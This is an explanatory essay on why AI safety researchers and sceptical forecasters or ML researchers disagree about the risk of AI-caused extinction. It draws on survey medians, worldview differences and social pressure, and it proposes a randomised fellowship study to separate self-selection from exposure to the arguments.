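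The two groups still differ partly because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average. If they did, they should raise it now. A sceptic who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% can therefore give at most a one in ten chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%, since a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. They can't expect the answer to any single question to bring it close to 20%.

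The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years. That is an odds ratio of only 1.6. The later deadline probably narrowed the gap more than the broader range of outcomes did. When the organisers kept the 2100 deadline and asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

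The two groups seem to give different estimates because they have different views of how the world works. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The groups also disagreed about how well humanity can coordinate to regulate AI, according to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

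The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. One commenter on the institute's summary thought this might follow from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, while those who expect continuity can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign for the concerned group's argument.

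If machine learning researchers and safety researchers also differ in general outlook, what they read and which jobs they chose would not fully explain the gap between their estimates. But outlook can influence job choice, because people who trust long theoretical arguments are more likely to find a career in AI safety worthwhile.

### What colleagues think

Social pressure is the hardest explanation to test, because people may not notice it. In the discussion under the 2021 safety survey, one researcher recalled two conversations with people who might be put off by high probabilities of advanced AI arriving soon. The researcher gave them unusually low numbers and noticed only afterwards.

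Bensinger listed several reasons for worried researchers to keep quiet in public. A panic about AI could make companies or countries race harder, or lead to badly designed regulation, and researchers don't want to be accused of starting one. An unusual view also takes more work to defend. These reasons would lower public estimates but should have less effect on a survey that doesn't publish names.

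There is some evidence against strong pressure to conform within AI safety. Answers to the 2021 survey ranged from about 2% to 98%, and strong pressure to conform would probably have produced a narrower range. People in the field also tended to underestimate their colleagues' answers, so adjusting towards what they thought others believed would have lowered their own.

The adversarial collaboration, however, found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. This could mean that people go along with their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take it as a sign of surprising new evidence if people they trust changed their minds. Either way, two communities that mostly listen to their own members could keep giving very different estimates for a long time.

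Motives, as well as peers, could influence the estimates. A commenter on the collaboration pointed out that if safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which gives them a reason to want to be right. Machine learning researchers have a reason to want them to be wrong, since few people like to think that their life's work could kill everyone.

A reader of the 2021 survey proposed measuring deference by asking each person for two estimates, one based only on their own view of the arguments and one that takes into account what everyone else believes. The reader expected the second set of estimates to be closer together.

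### A study that could settle it

To separate selection from exposure, researchers would need to record people's estimates before they enter AI safety and follow them afterwards. A training fellowship with more good applicants than places could do this by choosing fellows by lottery and asking all the applicants for an estimate before the draw and every year after it.

If selection explains the gap, the fellowship applicants' estimates would start well above those of machine learning students, and winning a place would change them little. If the winners' estimates rose more than the losers', the cause would be either the arguments or spending time with other safety researchers. The organisers could distinguish between these by giving half of the losers the same readings to study alone. A rise in that group's estimates would suggest that the arguments were the cause, while a rise only among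 the fellows would suggest social pressure, or that people need discussion to absorb the material.

Such a study would detect a ten-point effect about three times in four if it had 100 winners and 100 losers, and if changes in their estimates varied as much as the answers to the 2026 summit survey. It would also have to track people who leave the field. If people who stop worrying quit, the median estimate among those who remain will rise even if none of them has changed their mind.
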